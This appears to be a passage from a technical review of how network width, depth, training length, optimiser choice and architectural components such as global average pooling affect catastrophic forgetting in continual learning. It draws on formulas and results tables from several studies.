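$$L_{t-1}(w_t) - L_{t-1}(w_{t-1}) \le D_t \max_{\|w - w_{t-1}\| \le D_t} \|\nabla L_{t-1}(w)\|$$

A shorter move lowers the limit by reducing the first factor and shrinking the region in which the old task's gradient could be large. Very wide networks can operate in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, so Mirzadeh and colleagues expected this distance to fall with width. They found that wider networks stayed closer to the task 1 solution throughout the sequence on both benchmarks.

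However, they measured relative distance, while the formula uses the actual distance. With a common method of initialisation, the overall size of a square weight matrix grows with the square root of its width, so it is eight times as large at 2,048 units as at 32. The relative distance would then fall by a factor of eight even if the weights moved just as far. The researchers responded to this objection by pointing out that deeper networks also have more weights but show no such fall. This weakens the objection, but it is not a measurement of the actual distance.

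Guha and Lakshman fitted a curve to their measurements of relative distance between tasks 1 and 2. The distance fell in proportion to $W^{-0.31}$ on Rotated MNIST and $W^{-0.12}$ on rotated Fashion-MNIST, where $W$ is the width. To halve the distance, a network would have to be about 9 times as wide on Rotated MNIST and over 300 times as wide on rotated Fashion-MNIST. Width also had a much weaker effect on forgetting in Fashion-MNIST. They derive a limit on forgetting that shrinks at the same rate, but they assume the relation between width and distance instead of proving it.

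A proof does exist for a simpler case. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* analyses a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units in the lazy regime, trained on artificial tasks whose cluster centres are orthogonal. For $K$ tasks with $T$ steps each, the bound on forgetting contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{\eta^2 T^2 K^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Doubling the number of steps per task quadruples this term, and offsetting that requires 16 times the width. Other terms depend on the amount of data and its noise, and do not shrink with width. In the same paper's experiments, widening from 100 to 1,000 units helped, but widening further to 10,000 made almost no difference.

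If width helps by keeping the weights close to their old values, longer training should weaken the benefit. Ramasesh and colleagues did find that width had almost no effect on forgetting after 30 epochs per task.

### Rare classes in long sequences

Tasks never recur in Rotated MNIST or Split CIFAR-100, but Lesort and colleagues also tested width on long sequences with recurring classes, using their SCoLe (Scaling Continual Learning) framework. They trained ResNets on 1,000 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, with one epoch per task, a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum. Some classes appeared far more often than others. The table shows average accuracy over the last 100 tasks, grouped by how often a class was expected to appear.

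| Share of tasks that include the class | Width 1× | Width 2× | Width 4× | Width 8× | Width 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 41.4% | 43.8% | 44.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| 1–10% | 15.4% | 18.2% | 22.3% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.1–1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.01–0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Greater width helped most with classes that appeared once every 10 to 100 tasks, doubling accuracy on them. The paper's text places the main gain among classes ten times rarer, but its table doesn't support that. Accuracy on the most frequent classes rose by only 4.5 points. The rarest classes were expected to appear less than once in the whole sequence, so no network could have learned them reliably.

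These scores measure forgetting less directly than the earlier ones. A wide network could do better on a class that returns every 50 tasks because it retains more between appearances or because it learns more from each one.

A wider network might also have room for rare classes that a narrow network leaves out. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) studies this in a simple linear model that trains on a mixture of tasks at once, so there is no task switch to cause forgetting. Its theory predicts that a model of width $N$ keeps the $N$ most useful features, where usefulness is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. In a test with 32 equally important tasks of very different frequencies, the tenth most common task needed a width of about 10 and the twentieth about 20, almost exactly as predicted. Some of the gain in SCoLe could therefore come from capacity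 for rare classes instead of better retention, and the published accuracies aren't enough to tell the two apart.

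## When does extra width fail to help?

Extra width mostly stops reducing forgetting when a network keeps changing its features on every new task, as it tends to do in long training. Wider networks forget less when their features barely change. Graldi and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it directly, and it fits most of the studies that seem to disagree. It leaves some results unexplained, including those with Adam, where widening a network made no consistent difference to forgetting.

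### Training each task to the end

In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues tested width by training networks on the two halves of CIFAR-10 in sequence. They widened three convolutional networks: a VGG, which is a plain stack of layers; a ResNet, which adds connections that skip over layers; and a DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. Every network fit its training images perfectly after 30 epochs per task. Wider networks did better on each task, but the drop in accuracy on task 1 hardly depended on width, even though the widest networks had roughly ten times as many weights as the narrowest.

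The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so a tenfold range in weights meant only about a threefold range in width for these networks. On Split CIFAR-100, Mirzadeh and colleagues saw forgetting fall by about 2.6 points per doubling of width. At that rate, tripling the width would reduce forgetting by about 4 points, which could be hard to detect in an experiment with only two tasks.

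Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, trained ten-layer WideResNets on Split CIFAR-10, Split CIFAR-100 and a similar split of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. With five epochs per task, wider networks forgot less, but with 50 epochs, forgetting no longer fell with width. They also trained fully connected networks on nine Rotated MNIST tasks for five epochs each, at widths far beyond normal use, and forgetting fell steadily as width increased.

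The results line up well with training length:

| Study | Networks | Epochs per task | Did forgetting fall with width? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | MLPs and WideResNets | 5 | Yes |
| Guha and Lakshman | MLPs on rotated digits | 5 | Yes |
| Wenger and colleagues | MLPs on rotated digits | 5 | Yes |
| Wenger and colleagues | WideResNets | 5 | Yes |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet | 30 | Hardly |
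| Wenger and colleagues | WideResNets | 50 | No |

Wenger and colleagues think that short training made their wide WideResNets look better at retaining earlier tasks than they were. After five epochs the networks had not finished learning, and the wider ones were further behind, so they had less accuracy to lose. After 50 epochs the networks had learned each task well and could forget more.

That explains the five-epoch runs of Wenger and colleagues but not the runs of Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which learning accuracy rose with width while forgetting fell. The difference may come from tuning. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose hyperparameters separately for each network, while Wenger and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9 for every WideResNet, which may have suited the wide networks poorly in short runs. In Guha and Lakshman's rotated-digit experiments, learning accuracy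 also rose with width, from 93.0% to 95.6%, as forgetting fell. Extra width can therefore reduce forgetting in short training without lowering learning accuracy.

The 50-epoch result does not depend on this argument. Wenger and colleagues measured how far the weights moved over the whole sequence, relative to the size of the initial weights. In the MLPs this distance approached zero as width grew, as happens in the lazy regime. In the WideResNets it stayed large, even at widths beyond those in normal use. This relative measure tends to be smaller for wide networks, so the large values are good evidence that the WideResNets were not lazy.

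The tangent kernel of a network at initialisation differs from its infinite-width limit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. But in one proof, the width needed to approximate that limit to a given accuracy grows with the sixth power of the number of layers. Ignoring constants, a ten-layer network would need about a million units per layer.

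Wenger and colleagues also tested how close networks are to their linear approximations, using a condition from a theory of fast training. A score above 0.5 means the network's derivatives change too much for the theory to apply. A WideResNet training on 400 CIFAR-10 images scored many orders of magnitude above 0.5 at every width they could feasibly test, and its score rose with more images. Even a network with one hidden layer, fitting only 16 data points, failed the condition at widths of up to ten million units. How close a network stays to its linear approximation therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on width.

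### When forgetting stays flat but accuracy rises

Average forgetting can fail to reflect an improvement if wider networks reach higher accuracy before they forget. In the 2020 test on CIFAR-10, wider networks started with higher accuracy on task 1 and lost about as much as narrower ones, so they finished with higher accuracy.

Guha and Lakshman's results show how large this effect can be. They trained MLPs for five epochs per task on photographs of house numbers and on German traffic signs, with each dataset rotated in five steps like Rotated MNIST. The table compares networks with 32 units per hidden layer to the widest they trained, which had 65,536 units per layer for one hidden layer and 32,768 for two or three.

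| Data | Hidden layers | Forgetting, narrow | Forgetting, wide | Learning accuracy, narrow | Learning accuracy, wide | Average accuracy, narrow | Average accuracy, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 1 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 69.8% | 73.4% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| House numbers | 2 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 69.9% | 80.5% | 30.6% | 37.7% |
| House numbers | 3 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 68.3% | 80.0% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
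| Traffic signs | 1 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 72.4% | 74.3% | 46.3% | 54.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 35.8 | 30.8 | 70.6% | 75.9% | 41.1% | 49.4% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 66.6% | 75.8% | 39.9% | 46.6% |

On house numbers, extra width did little or nothing to reduce forgetting, and with two hidden layers it made forgetting slightly worse. Average accuracy still rose by 7 to 10 points in every case because the wide networks learned each task better. With three hidden layers, the wide network also lost a smaller share of its learning accuracy, about 54% compared with about 62% for the narrower one.

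WideResNets also gained little from extra width. Widening them twentyfold reduced forgetting from 43.8 to 40.1 points on house numbers and from 45.6 to 40.9 on traffic signs. All these runs were short, so training length does not explain why width helped so much less here than on Rotated MNIST.

### Holding the amount of feature learning constant

Widening an ordinary network does two things at once. It adds units, and it reduces how much the value of each unit changes during training. Graldi and colleagues separated these effects by changing how the network scales its output. If the last hidden layer has $N$ units with inputs $h_i(x)$ and output weights $w_i$, then

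$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi(h_i(x))$$

A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the output, so the units have to change more to move the output by the same amount. If the learning rate grows with $\gamma^2$, each unit changes during training by an amount proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt{N}$.

In the standard scaling, which is equivalent to PyTorch's default, $\gamma$ is 1 at every width, so quadrupling the width halves the change in each unit. The maximal update parameterization (μP) instead sets $\gamma = \gamma_0\sqrt{N}$. The two square roots cancel, so the change in each unit is proportional to $\gamma_0$ at any width.

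The researchers matched the two scalings at a width of 64, so a standard network of width $N$ is the same as a μP network with $\gamma_0 = \sqrt{64/N}$. The value of $\gamma_0$ is 1 at a width of 64, 0.5 at 256 and 0.125 at 4,096. Widening a standard network therefore reduces its feature learning.

In one experiment, six-layer ResNets were trained with plain SGD on Split CIFAR-10, with five tasks of two classes and five epochs per task. Under the standard scaling, the forgetting rate (the relative drop in accuracy) fell as the networks widened. Under μP with $\gamma_0 = 1$, widening the networks did not reduce forgetting, and the curves for the wider networks almost coincided.

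The same split appeared in MLPs that learned two versions of Permuted MNIST with only 30 training images. Graldi and colleagues could also calculate how an infinitely wide version of these networks would train, and as the real networks got wider, their forgetting approached the calculated values. Even infinite width does not prevent forgetting if the features keep changing.

They then varied $\gamma_0$ and measured how much the network's internal features for old images changed during later tasks. At low values, features barely changed and forgetting was low. Above roughly 0.1, feature change and forgetting both rose sharply. Across widths and values of $\gamma_0$, feature change correlated strongly with forgetting.

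Very low values of $\gamma_0$ also impaired learning. As $\gamma_0$ rose towards 0.1, the error on newly learned tasks fell quickly while forgetting hardly grew. Above 0.1, forgetting grew quickly and learning improved less. Average accuracy was therefore highest at a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1 on both Split CIFAR-10 and Permuted MNIST. But when the networks trained on all the data together, more feature learning was always better.

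The best value of $\gamma_0$ was the same at every width, so a developer could find it with a small network and reuse it in a large one. Past this point, extra units neither reduced forgetting nor raised final accuracy.

Below the threshold, wider networks forgot less even when $\gamma_0$ was the same, which complicates Graldi and colleagues' conclusion that scale has no benefit of its own. They found no matching change in how width affected the features, so laziness, at least as they measured it, does not explain all of the benefit. Above the threshold, width slightly increased forgetting in the small MLP experiment. They leave both effects for future work.

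The threshold could also be sharp partly because of the set-up. The learning rate grew with the square of $\gamma_0$, and other research suggests that this makes it too large when $\gamma_0$ is high, so some of the sudden rise in forgetting may come from oversized steps.

### Why longer training cancels the benefit

This account gives a reason for the difference between five epochs and 50. The standard scaling makes a wide network lazier for a given amount of training, but more training gives the features more time to change. Graldi and colleagues checked this on Split CIFAR-10 under the standard scaling. Longer training increased feature change and forgetting, and reduced the advantage of wide networks. The best training length for average accuracy depended on the width.

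The same explanation plausibly applies to the 2020 experiments, in which the networks trained for 30 epochs per task with momentum. However, Ramasesh and colleagues did not measure how feature change varied with width, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with feature learning held constant. Their result could also be due to the small range of widths they tested.

Feature learning may also explain why depth made forgetting worse in the experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues. Adding layers increases feature learning under both scalings. When Graldi and colleagues deepened networks of width 64, the forgetting rate first rose, and then the networks stopped learning altogether. They repeated the test with a version of μP that also divides each layer's contribution by the square root of the depth, and forgetting and learning accuracy then stayed stable as depth increased. They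 describe this evidence as preliminary. Deeper networks also didn't learn Split CIFAR-10 any better, possibly because the tasks are too easy.

### How task similarity moves the threshold

The best amount of feature learning depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues varied task similarity in Permuted MNIST by shuffling only part of the image, starting from the centre. They defined similarity as the share of pixels left in place, from 0 (every pixel is shuffled) to 1 (all the tasks are identical).

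When the tasks were more similar, features changed less at every value of $\gamma_0$, forgetting rose sharply only at a higher $\gamma_0$, and the best $\gamma_0$ moved towards 1. Similar tasks let a network learn richer features without forgetting much, while very different tasks favour a lazier network. Widening a standard network makes it lazier, so extra width should help most when the tasks differ a lot, and could even reduce final accuracy when they are nearly the same.

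They found a related pattern on Tiny ImageNet by changing the number of classes per task. With five tasks of two classes each, width did not reduce forgetting and an intermediate $\gamma_0$ was best, as on Split CIFAR-10. With five tasks of 40 classes each, the best $\gamma_0$ was 1. The researchers reason that tasks with more classes cover more varied images and so overlap more. This test is less direct than the shuffled-pixel experiment, because a 40-class task also has 20 times as many images as a two-class task, and so 20 times as many training steps per epoch.

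### What the theoretical bounds require

Guha and Lakshman derived a formula in which the benefit of width diminishes. It limits how much the network's output for an old input can change between the end of task $t$ and the end of a later task $t'$. Leaving out factors for the sizes of the inputs and weights, the limit for a network with $L$ layers of width $W$ is proportional to

$$(t'-t)\; L\,2^{L}\; W^{-b}$$

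The limit grows in proportion to the number of later tasks and exponentially with depth, and it falls slowly with width. The exponent $b$ is the measured rate at which the relative distance moved by the weights fell with width. With the measured values, each doubling of width lowers the limit by 19% on Rotated MNIST and 8% on rotated Fashion-MNIST.

The formula assumes that the relative distance falls at this rate for every layer and every new task, so it can't show that wide networks are lazy. If the distance stays large as width grows, as it did in the fully trained WideResNets, then $b$ is effectively zero and the formula predicts no benefit from width.

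Even where the assumption holds, the limit poorly predicts how much extra width reduces forgetting. Widening the network from 32 to 65,536 units on Rotated MNIST lowered the limit by about 91% but measured forgetting by only 29%. On Fashion-MNIST, the limit fell by about 60% and measured forgetting by 3%. The two can differ this much because an upper limit can be loose and a change in output does not translate directly into a change in accuracy. The formula is therefore better at explaining why returns diminish than how quickly they do.

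*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* criticises this result for ignoring the training algorithm and the number of examples. Its own analysis of lazy networks includes both, but it also requires a quadratic function in place of ReLU, fixed output weights, and tasks in which each class forms two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, the rise in the training loss of task $k$ after all $K$ tasks is at most of the order of

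$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d^2(\log d)^c} \;+\; \frac{\eta^2T^2K^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps per task, $n$ is the number of examples in each later task, $m$ is the width of the hidden layer, $c$ is a positive constant, and some logarithmic factors are left out. Because of the first two terms, even an infinitely wide network is not guaranteed to be free of forgetting. The first term shrinks with more examples of the later tasks. This is surprising, since those examples have nothing to do with the old task, but a larger sample contains less random noise for the network to fit, and it was this noise that disturbed the old task.

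All three terms grow with the number of steps, so long training can cancel the benefit of width even in the lazy regime. In an experiment with six tasks, doubling the steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered the loss on task 1 immediately after training on it, but raised the loss on task 1 at the end of the sequence.

The width that guarantees little forgetting grows as $d^8K^4$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $K$ is the number of tasks. For ten input dimensions and three tasks, that is about 8 billion units, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the experiments, far smaller networks benefited from extra width, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

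Wenger and colleagues suggest that limiting how the weights move would help more than widening the network. The second analysis qualifies this for one common method, which penalizes the squared distance from the previous task's weights. It proves that, in the lazy regime, training with this penalty is equivalent to training without it at a smaller learning rate. For example, if the learning rate times the penalty strength is 0.01, 100 steps with the penalty are equivalent to 100 steps without it at 63% of the learning rate. The proof does not cover methods that control the direction of movement, such as those that avoid changing the network's predictions on old tasks.

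### Width under Adam

Benjamin and colleagues trained MLPs of increasing width on five Permuted MNIST tasks. Wider networks forgot less with SGD but not with Adam. Their ensemble theory predicted this difference, since it implies that width should help only if the optimiser resembles a Bayesian update, as SGD does and Adam does not. They acknowledge that the difference could have other causes.

Guha and Lakshman repeated their width experiments with Adam and reported very similar results to those with SGD. Their own numbers for Rotated MNIST do not support this:

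| Hidden units | Forgetting with SGD | Forgetting with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| 256 | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| 2,048 | 31.2 | 43.4 |
| 16,384 | 27.9 | 44.7 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | 41.0 |

Forgetting with SGD fell steadily as width increased, while with Adam it fluctuated between 39 and 45 points across all 12 widths. Learning accuracy with Adam stayed close to 95%, so differences in how well the networks learned can't explain the lack of a trend. On rotated Fashion-MNIST, forgetting with Adam varied between 50 and 54 points, again with no clear trend.

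A simpler explanation than the Bayesian one is that width does not make Adam lazy. At its first update, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. If a unit sums the outputs of the layer below, each equal to 1, one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.001 can change its value by about 0.03 when that layer has 32 units and by about 33 when it has 32,768. Unless the learning rate shrinks as the network widens, each step changes a wider network more. Guha and Lakshman kept all other settings fixed as they varied the width. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require lowering Adam's learning rate as width grows and measuring how much the features change.

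Benjamin and colleagues reported gains on Split CIFAR-100 from widening ConvNeXt-Tiny, but they used their own update rule, so their results don't show how width affects forgetting under ordinary SGD. The wider networks also learned single tasks better, so the gain on the whole sequence can't all be credited to retention.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Large models seem to forget less if they have already trained on a broad dataset. According to Wenger and colleagues, *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that forgetting fell systematically as the model and its pretraining dataset grew. Benjamin and colleagues add that the benefit held across architectures, tasks and pretraining methods, although most of the runs used SGD with a momentum of 0.9. Graldi and colleagues point out that models that started from random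 weights did not benefit from scale, which here means the overall size of the model, not its width alone.

The Tiny ImageNet experiments may explain why pretrained models differ from those trained from scratch. With 40 classes per task, features changed a lot during the first task, but during later tasks the change stopped growing once $\gamma_0$ was high enough, as though the network had become lazy after task 1. Forgetting also began to fall again as $\gamma_0$ increased, which did not happen with two classes per task. Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect. They propose that the first task was varied enough to teach features that later tasks could reuse, so those features needed little change.

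In these runs, wider networks forgot less and had higher average accuracy, even though the scaling did not make them lazier. This matches the 2022 finding and, unlike the 2022 study, isolates width. But the "pretraining" was a single task of 40 classes, much smaller than the datasets used to pretrain large models. Marek and colleagues extend the finding on scale to language models but, like the 2022 study, do not isolate width.

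## Which parts of a convolutional network change what it retains?

When a network is given the task's identity, the width of the input to its final classifier has the largest effect on how much it forgets. Widening that input cut the average forgetting of ResNet-18 on Split CIFAR-100 from 36.8 to 11.2 points, and the network learned new tasks about as well as before. Max pooling and batch normalisation mainly help a network learn, but batch normalisation can also greatly increase forgetting if the inputs change sharply between tasks. Skip connections make little difference in shallow networks.

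Most of this evidence comes from *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues compared whole architectures and then changed one component at a time. Later studies support their finding about the classifier in the task-incremental setting, but the finding does not carry over to networks that must choose among the classes of all tasks.

### The components

In a convolutional layer, each small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, slides across the image and produces one channel, a map of where the grid's pattern occurs. The stride is the number of pixels the grid moves at a time, so a stride of 2 halves the map's height and width.

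Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small patch with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). Global average pooling replaces each whole map with its mean, usually just before the classifier.

Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, then scales and shifts the result by two learned numbers. At test time it uses running averages of the means and variances from training.

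A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. ResNets and WideResNets both use them.

### Plain networks, ResNets and transformers

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on their 20-task version of Split CIFAR-100 for ten epochs per task, and on Split ImageNet-1K, which has 10 tasks of 100 classes, for 60 epochs per task. Both benchmarks are task-incremental, with a separate output head for each task.

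Their plain convolutional networks (CNNs) had no pooling, normalisation or skip connections. In CNN x4, three convolutional layers with 128, 256 and 512 channels feed directly into the classifier. They also tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across all of them. For each architecture, they tried a grid of training settings and reported results for the best one, averaged over five runs.

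| Benchmark | Network | Weights | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | CNN x4 | 2.3 million | 76.4% | 8.7 | 68.1% |
| | CNN x16 | 26.9 million | 81.0% | 4.7 | 76.8% |
| | ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 74.9% | 36.8 | 45.0% |
| | ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 67.8% | 9.5 | 56.2% |
| | WideResNet-16-10 | 17.3 million | 86.9% | 37.6 | 51.3% |
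| | Smaller vision transformer | 8.8 million | 71.4% | 21.9 | 51.7% |
| | Larger vision transformer | 30.7 million | 67.4% | 12.2 | 60.4% |
| Split ImageNet-1K | CNN x6 | 24.2 million | 70.1% | 3.9 | 66.7% |
| | ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 83.3% | 19.0 | 66.1% |
| | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9 million | 85.8% | 21.7 | 63.2% |
| | ViT-Base | 86.1 million | 72.8% | 15.9 | 58.3% |
| | ViT-Large | 307.4 million | 73.2% | 10.6 | 60.7% |

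CNN x4 and ResNet-18 learned the CIFAR-100 tasks about equally well, but ResNet-18 forgot four times as much. The WideResNets learned each new task best but then forgot much of what they had learned. The vision transformers forgot less than the WideResNets but more than the plain networks, and finished below the plain networks on both benchmarks. Doubling the number of attention heads, which pass information between image patches, lowered the transformers' forgetting by only about two points.

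The plain networks had a much smaller advantage on ImageNet. CNN x6 forgot 15 points less than ResNet-50, but it also learned each task 13 points less well, so the two finished with almost the same average accuracy.

Small differences in these forgetting scores are not reliable. The formula that links the three scores implies that ResNet-50 forgot at least 12.2 points on Split CIFAR-100, but its reported score is 9.5. The forgetting scores in several other rows are also two to four points below the minimum the formula implies.

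Training settings also differed between architectures. On Split CIFAR-100, the plain networks did best with a learning rate of 0.05 and no momentum. ResNet-18 and the WideResNets did best with the same learning rate and a momentum of 0.8, which makes the effective step size five times as large. Some of the gap in forgetting could therefore come from the optimiser. But on ImageNet all the networks used the same learning rate and momentum, and the plain networks still forgot much less, so step size can't explain the whole gap.

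The difference between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues credit ResNet-50's low forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 to its final layers having four times as many channels. But they also trained ResNet-50 without momentum, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with batches of 64 images instead of 8, so its effective step size was 25 times smaller at the start of the sequence, and it learned less. On ImageNet, where the settings matched, ResNet-50 forgot slightly more than ResNet-34, whose final layers are as narrow as ResNet-18's.

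### Global average pooling and the classifier

The last convolutional layer of CNN x4 produces 512 maps of 4 × 4 values. Global average pooling replaces each map with its average, so the classifier takes 512 inputs instead of 8,192. Most modern convolutional networks include this step because it keeps the classifier small.

Mirzadeh and colleagues built a third network to test whether the averaging or the narrower classifier caused forgetting. It kept global average pooling but had 16 times as many channels in its last convolutional layer, so the classifier again had 8,192 inputs.

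| Network | Inputs to the classifier | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Average accuracy | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN x4 | 8,192 | 76.4% | 8.7 | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| CNN x4 with global average pooling | 512 | 66.1% | 14.3 | 60.1% | 76.9% |
| The same, with 16 times the final channels | 8,192 | 75.6% | 5.2 | 73.6% | 77.9% |

Adding global average pooling raised forgetting by more than half, and restoring the width more than reversed that increase, so averaging is not harmful in itself. However, the widened network has 32.3 million weights, compared with 2.3 million in the original, and its larger last layer could have helped in other ways.

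Global average pooling improved accuracy by 3.5 points under joint training. A designer who tests networks only on a fixed dataset would so keep it, although it hurts performance when the same classes arrive in sequence.

Removing global average pooling from ResNets had a much larger effect. On ImageNet, removing it completely would have made the classifier very large, so the researchers averaged over 4 × 4 patches instead, which made the classifier four times as wide.

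| Benchmark | Network | Learning accuracy, before → after | Average forgetting, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 74.9% → 74.2% | 36.8 → 11.2 | 45.0% → 67.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% → 73.0% | 9.5 → 6.6 | 56.2% → 71.4% |
| Split ImageNet-1K | ResNet-34 | 78.4% → 70.2% | 17.3 → 4.2 | 62.7% → 66.0% |
| Split ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 83.3% → 72.8% | 19.0 → 3.5 | 66.1% → 67.2% |

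The study's clearest result is for ResNet-18, where the change added about 6% to the network's weights, barely affected learning and raised average accuracy by 22 points. On ImageNet the networks also forgot far less, but they learned each task 8 to 10 points less well, so average accuracy rose by only 3.3 points for ResNet-34 and 1.1 for ResNet-50.

Removing global average pooling still reduced forgetting when Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs per task on Split CIFAR-100. ResNet-18 forgot 48.9 points with the pooling and 17.3 without it. In the WideResNets of Wenger and colleagues, by contrast, widening all the layers stopped reducing forgetting after 50 epochs.

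Any benefit of a wide classifier to old tasks must come from smaller changes in the shared layers, because later training does not change the old tasks' output heads. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest the same explanations they gave for width in general, such as lazier training, but did not test them for the classifier.

A new head with more inputs could leave the shared layers closer to their old values by fitting the new task faster, since the shared layers change only while there is error left to correct. As a rough calculation, suppose every input to the head equals 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.0001. One update then corrects about 5% of the error with 512 inputs and about 82% with 8,192 inputs.

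### When the network must identify the task

Global average pooling has the opposite effect in the class-incremental setting. *Revisiting Neural Networks for Continual Learning* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained ResNets on the 20 tasks of Split CIFAR-100 in both the task-incremental and class-incremental settings. The task-incremental networks used SGD with no protection against forgetting, while the class-incremental ones also replayed 2,000 stored images and trained for longer. The table shows accuracy over all classes after the last task.

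| Network | Task-incremental, with global average pooling | Task-incremental, without | Class-incremental, with | Class-incremental, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 38.1% | 63.0% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-32 | 25.8% | 55.5% | 37.9% | 22.6% |

Removing global average pooling added 25 to 30 points in the task-incremental setting. In the class-incremental setting, removing it lost ResNet-32 15 points and made little difference to ResNet-18. This may be because all classes there share a single output layer, so training on new classes directly changes the scores of old ones. A wider layer has more weights through which this can happen.

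Lu and colleagues also separated the width of the classifier from that of the rest of the network. They put a 1 × 1 convolutional layer in front of the classifier to change the number of channels without combining neighbouring pixels. This layer adds few weights, which makes it a tighter control than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues used.

| Channels in the first layer | Channels entering the classifier | Final accuracy, task-incremental | Final accuracy, class-incremental |
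|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 59.5% | 35.8% |
| 16 | 256 | 71.5% | 36.2% |
| 32 | 128 | 68.2% | 39.4% |
| 32 | 256 | 74.2% | 40.0% |
| 64 | 256 | 73.1% | 41.0% |

In the task-incremental setting, quadrupling the width of the narrowest network's classifier raised final accuracy by 12 points. Then quadrupling the width of all the other layers added less than 2 more. This supports the conclusion of Mirzadeh and colleagues, though the experiment did not measure forgetting.

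The class-incremental column shows the reverse. Widening only the classifier added at most 0.6 points, while widening the rest of the network added almost 5. The paper describes both widths as important in this setting, but nearly all of the gain in its results comes from the network's overall width.

In *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) changed the shape of ResNet-18 while keeping the number of weights almost constant, at about 11 million. The networks learned ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in ten class-incremental steps with 2,000 stored images. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that accuracy on each task peaked right after the network learned it.

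| Layers | Starting channels | Classifier | Accuracy on new tasks | Average forgetting | Implied final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 64 | Standard | 86.4% | 35.8 | 54.2% |
| 10 | 96 | Standard | 83.4% | 33.2 | 53.6% |
| 18 | 64 | Four times as wide | 84.6% | 34.2 | 53.9% |
| 26 | 52 | Standard | 86.7% | 36.0 | 54.3% |

The wider classifier reduced forgetting by only 1.6 points, about as much as scores varied between runs, and it lowered accuracy on new tasks by a similar amount. The shallower, wider network behaved similarly. The researchers conclude that architectures that retain more also learn new tasks less well, but the implied final accuracies suggest that none of the four shapes was better overall.

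Dual-Arch uses two networks. A deep, thin one is trained only to learn each new task. A wide, shallow one then learns the same task, partly by imitating the first network's outputs, while an ordinary method such as replay helps it retain old tasks. In the reported experiments, Dual-Arch got better results than single networks while using up to 87% fewer weights.

### Max pooling and skip connections

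Mirzadeh and colleagues added components to their plain networks one at a time on Split CIFAR-100.

| Network | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN x4 | 76.4% | 8.7 | 68.1% |
| With skip connections | 76.6% | 8.9 | 68.2% |
| With average pooling | 76.3% | 8.3 | 68.5% |
| With max pooling | 83.3% | 9.3 | 74.4% |
| With batch normalisation | 81.7% | 8.1 | 74.0% |
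| With skip connections, max pooling and batch normalisation | 83.7% | 6.5 | 77.7% |

Max pooling raised average accuracy by 6 points, entirely through better learning. The networks with pooling used a stride of 1 in their convolutions to keep the maps the same size after pooling, so they also examined more positions in each image. The network with average pooling used the same stride and gained nothing, so the benefit came from taking the maximum. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that max pooling may pick out edges and other simple features more sharply, but they leave this for later work.

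In the ResNets of Lu, Feng and colleagues, which already had skip connections and normalisation, replacing strided convolution with max pooling raised final accuracy by less than 2 points in the task-incremental setting. A component that helps a plain network a lot may add little to a network that already has other aids to training.

Skip connections had almost no effect in the plain networks, which were only three layers deep. Designers introduced skip connections to make deep networks trainable, so a shallow network has little to gain. In the deeper ResNets of the 2024 study, without global average pooling, they raised final task-incremental accuracy from 57.7% to 63.0% in ResNet-18 and from 38.3% to 55.5% in ResNet-32. Lu and colleagues do not report learning accuracy for this test, so these gains may come from better learning rather than less forgetting.

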